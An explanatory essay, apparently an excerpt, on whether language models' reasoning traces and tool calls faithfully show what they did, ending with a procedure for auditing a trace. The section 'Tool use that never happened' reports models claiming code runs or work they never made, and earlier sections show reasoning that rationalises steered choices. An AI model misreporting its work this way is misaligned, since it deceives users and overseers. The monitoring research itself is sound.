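The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a broader argument of this kind in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), about agents in which a language model does one understandable task at a time and passes on the result in a form people can read. He argued that this makes it easier to tell what the whole system is doing and why, and gives people more places to intervene. Such an agent can also reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, and he thought a weaker model would be less likely to deceive its developers.

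Critics replied that they expected developers to start training whole agents on long tasks and rewarding the result, which would move more of the planning inside the model and make its written reasoning less faithful. Christiano offered to bet that the gaps between a model's snap answers, its written reasoning and its use of tools would keep widening, and a later commenter cited MINT in support. But MINT shows at most that tools help a model solve tasks, and doesn't test whether a person can follow how the model uses them.

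Much as the critics forecast, developers now commonly use reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. Tool calls have still stayed readable because the harness has to be able to run them, but that requirement doesn't apply to the model's reasons for making a call.

### Editing the steps in Breaking the Chain

If a written step explains an answer, changing the step should change the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. Six were Qwen 3 models run with their reasoning mode off, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

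In each task, the model first writes an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, and then gives an answer that follows from it by a fixed rule. In RiceChem, for example, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking each item on a list true or false, and the grade is the number of items marked true. Qwen3-8B marked seven of eight items true for an answer about silicon and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one of the seven to false, put the edited list into the model's output and let the model continue from the words "Final grade". It wrote 6, which matches the edited list.

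The paper has two main measures of faithfulness. Let m be the structure that the model writes, y its answer, and C(m) the answer that follows from m by the rule. After the researchers replace m with an edited version m\*, the model gives a new answer y\*. Then

F_ID = the share of tasks in which y = C(m)

F_Strong = the share of tasks in which y = C(m) and also y\* = C(m\*).

A model can score well on F_ID without using its checklist if it works out the answer from the question and the checklist happens to agree. Scoring well on F_Strong this way is harder, because the edit makes the checklist point to a different answer. The difference between the two scores is the faithfulness gap.

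The researchers introduce an error into the model's structure if it is right and correct it if it is wrong. In one correction, Qwen3-8B had marked four items true but given a grade of 6. (The paper mistakenly describes this list as supporting a 6.) With the corrected list, which had two true items, the model answered 2. It followed the edit, but the run still fails F_Strong because the first grade didn't match the first list.

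The table gives averages over all 12 models, calculated from the paper's results for each model. The first three columns describe the task, and the scores are percentages.

| Dataset | Task | Structure | F_ID | F_Strong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | grade a chemistry answer | checklist | 63.3 | 45.6 | 17.7 |
| AVeriTeC | check a factual claim | answers to yes-or-no questions | 69.8 | 45.6 | 24.2 |
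| TabFact | check a claim against a table | database-style query | 29.2 | 21.9 | 7.3 |
| CRUXEval | predict a program's output | values of variables at each line | 46.3 | 22.7 | 23.6 |

The paper's text gives the three larger gaps as around 18 to 23 points, but these results match that range only if Qwen3-235B, the largest model, is excluded. TabFact's small gap isn't a good sign, because the models' answers rarely matched their own queries even before an edit.

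A model that reasons well can still show a large gap. One CRUXEval example has a function that adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the model correctly writes y = 4 and answers 8. The researchers change the trace to y = 7, so the "faithful" answer is 14, but the function still returns 8. A model that answers 8 has ignored the edit and got the original question right. Qwen3-235B may have fallen from 74% on F_ID to 16% on F_Strong because it reads code well enough to get the output from the function without the trace.

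The test therefore measures whether a person can steer a model by editing its steps. That matters to a doctor who corrects a diagnostic checklist and expects the diagnosis to change. The test gives weaker evidence about whether the model used its steps when nobody had edited them.

The standard prompt doesn't include a warning that someone may have changed the structure. Somov and colleagues added one, along with an instruction to trust the structure over everything else, and concluded that this helped only a little. Their full results are more mixed. On AVeriTeC, F_Strong rose from 50% to 76% for Qwen3-32B and from 59% to 75% for Llama-3.1-70B, but fell from 31% to 21% for Qwen3-8B. Some of the larger models' apparent unfaithfulness on that task was probably a sensible response to a contradictory prompt.

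The researchers also trained two models to prefer answers that followed the edited structure. Qwen3-8B's F_Strong rose from 52% to 73% on RiceChem. On AVeriTeC, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% but its F_Strong fell from 31% to 29%, so a model can become much more accurate without becoming easier to steer.

### When a tool applies the rule

In a second experiment, each of eight models had to pass its checklist, query or program trace to a tool, which applied the rule. The tool's result counted as the model's answer. The gap fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and dataset. The main exceptions were two small models on RiceChem, with gaps of 26 and 18 points.

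This doesn't show that the models' reasoning became more faithful. The tool always applies the rule correctly, so the result depends only on whether the model copied the structure into the call. For RiceChem, that means writing out a list of true and false values already in the context.

A designer changed the system around the model so that the answer now depends on the checklist. A teacher who corrects an item can therefore be confident that the grade will reflect the correction. How the model filled in the checklist is as unclear as before.

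Somov and colleagues interpret the result in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They conclude that the gap was largely computational, meaning the models had trouble applying the rule in text, but that on CRUXEval capable models were bypassing the trace. Copying would succeed under either interpretation. A better test would give the model the edited structure without the original question. If the model could then apply the rule, but failed when the question was present, it was probably answering from the question.

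The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The section on tools gives the original AVeriTeC gaps for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B as 63 and 62 points, while the main results table lists them as 41 and 17. With the tool, both models' gaps were 3 points or less.

Connecting the answer to the structure lowered average accuracy from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval, and barely changed it on RiceChem. A likely reason is that a model can write a faulty query and still answer correctly by looking at the table, whereas the tool runs the faulty query. The experiment also ended with the tool's result. In ordinary use, the model then writes a reply, and it may ignore the result or invent one if the tool fails.

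### Why the model made this call

A trace may not show why the model chose a particular computation, or whether it needed one. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that had to set a ticket's priority according to whether two counts exceeded 20. The agent set the priority to 2 without doing the required counting. The true counts were 20 and 18, so 2 was correct. A grader that checked only the priority would pass this run, but a reader of the trace can see that the counting is missing.

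A call that is present but useless is harder to spot. In some image tasks, a model can crop or enlarge part of a picture before it answers. *FaithEyes* (2026) cites figures from other researchers in which only about half of the correct answers came with a call that captured the object in question. A developer who rewards every call that accompanies a right answer may simply get more calls. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that the model's stated reason for a call may be a justification written after the fact, so it isn't a safe guide either.

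### Whether the choice came before the reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could detect a model's decision to call a tool before it had written any reasoning. They recorded the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first word of reasoning. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the run would end in a tool call.

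The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both sets of tasks. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random run with a tool call than to a random run without one, so guessing gives 0.5. The high scores could mean that the model had already chosen whether to make a call, or that the request made the right choice obvious.

The researchers therefore also changed the activations as the model ran, adding a multiple of the average difference between runs with and without a tool call. On one set of tasks, the strongest push towards a call changed 62 of 100 decisions for Qwen3-4B and 21 of 100 for GLM-Z1-9B, while a push in an unrelated direction changed none.

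In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replies that it can't play music. After the push, it reasoned that setting the volume to 100 was the correct action and made that call. Someone who read only the trace would see a poor argument and no sign that the researchers had caused the decision.

This is good evidence that written reasoning can rationalise a choice that had another cause. It is weaker evidence that models normally choose before they reason, because the researchers kept pushing the model towards a choice while it wrote its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a different pattern in a model trained to decide whether to intervene. When the model reasoned first, a probe for its decision did little better than a text-only classifier until near the end of the reasoning, when the probe's AUROC rose to 0.976.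 When the same model answered without reasoning, the probe could detect the decision from the start, with an AUROC of 0.997.

A late rise like this is hard to interpret, because a probe may detect a word that the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined points where Qwen3.5-4B was about to name a wrong option in the middle of its reasoning. One probe identified that option 96.6% of the time. Another, trained to find the model's final answer at the same points, was right 22.1% of the time, close to chance. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the upcoming option. We therefore can't yet use probes to tell when a model's answer is fixed, and someone reading only the trace doesn't have the probe results.

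### Tool use that never happened

A model can also describe a tool call that it never made. In 2025, the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run Python anyway, sometimes on its own laptop, and defended these claims when the user questioned them. Transluce suggested that this may have happened partly because the model could no longer see its reasoning from earlier turns. If so, it may have made up an answer when the user asked how it got a result.

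According to OpenAI's system card, the released version of o3 could run Python and search the web while it reasoned, so its claims to have run code would often have been true. A user would have needed a log of the tool calls, not just the reply, to tell the true claims from the false ones.

*CacheRL* (2026) describes a model in training that was supposed to search for recent papers but never made the call. It planned the layout of its reply, wrote that it would help with the search, and stopped. Planning the reply instead of doing the task appeared in 6% of training runs.

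When a model uses no tool, there is no log to check, but its reasoning may still show that it is making a false claim. Halstead and Westover asked OpenAI's o3-mini to carry out a piece of code by hand, exactly as written. They report that on difficult requests like this, a model's reasoning often shows that it is claiming work it hasn't done, which they call intentional deception. Whether or not that term is right, the reasoning revealed a false claim that readers couldn't have detected from the answer alone.

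### How far readers can rely on the reasoning

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) planted a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They used 7,186 problems and 12 open reasoning models, and counted only cases where the planted argument led away from the model's own conclusion. To pass, a model had to give reasoning that agreed with its answer both with and without the planted argument, unless it explained the change. The argument also had to change either the reasoning's conclusion or the answer.

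By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, with the worst results in mathematics and code. Most failures were unexplained contradictions between the reasoning and the answer. But the paper's formula also fails a model that spots the planted error, explains it and returns to its original conclusion, because the conclusion hasn't changed. The 49.7% therefore includes some behaviour that a user would want. Accuracy did not predict faithfulness well once the researchers allowed for differences between models and tasks.

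These were open models. Developers of the leading models report that their models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what three companies had disclosed by mid-October. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, but still legible and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. These reports rest mostly on the companies' own private tests, so outsiders can't easily check or compare them.

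Davies and Bearman list five conditions for monitoring a model through its reasoning. The model must need written reasoning for complex work, and the text must be readable and faithful. A monitor must be able to detect harmful behaviour from the reasoning, and do so better than from the model's actions alone. As the reasoning becomes less informative, a reviewer has to rely more on the log of tool calls.

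A second model isn't a dependable reviewer either. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had three OpenAI models judge analyses of security flaws in code. The models saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. They marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect and rated most of the rest correct or partly correct. Two human experts agreed with each other moderately well on the same material, so it was possible to judge the analyses with some consistency.

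### A procedure for auditing a trace

1. Establish what the record contains. It may have the model's raw reasoning, a summary by the provider or only an explanation written for the user. Each version can leave out doubts and corrections that were in the one before. Check too that the harness logged any calls made inside code.
2. List every claim that the model ran, searched for or checked something, and find the call and observation for each one. Treat a claim without a call as unsupported.
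3. Trace every figure in the answer back to an observation, the question or a written step. Note whether the model had seen the evidence when it first used the figure. If the figure appears earlier, the model may have guessed it and then looked for confirmation.
4. Rerun the calculations and code, in order if the interpreter kept its variables. For a search, read the saved observation, because the live result may have changed.
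5. Compare the computation with the question. In the museum run, a correct product of the price and the 2024 visitor figure would pass every check so far.
6. Change one observation or written step and run the model again from that point. Do this several times, and repeat the unedited version as often.
7. Mark each link between the question and the answer as supported, unsupported or assumed, as Li and colleagues recommend for claims about a model's reasoning.

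With an open model, an auditor can make the sixth step more sensitive by measuring probabilities. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replace one step of the reasoning with an irrelevant fact and let the model rewrite everything after it. The score for that step is

s = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′),

where q is the question, a the original answer, r the original reasoning and r′ the new version. A score of s means that the original answer has become e^s times less likely. For Qwen3-8B, the average score was 0.58 on school mathematics problems, a factor of about 1.8, and 0.09 on yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, a factor of about 1.1. A low score doesn't prove that a step was decorative, since the model may have repaired the damage when it rewrote the rest.

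For the museum run, an auditor could mark the visitor figure as supported by the saved search result, and the product as supported by rerunning the calculation. The auditor would still be assuming that the model took its total from the calculator until they tested this by altering the calculator's result.
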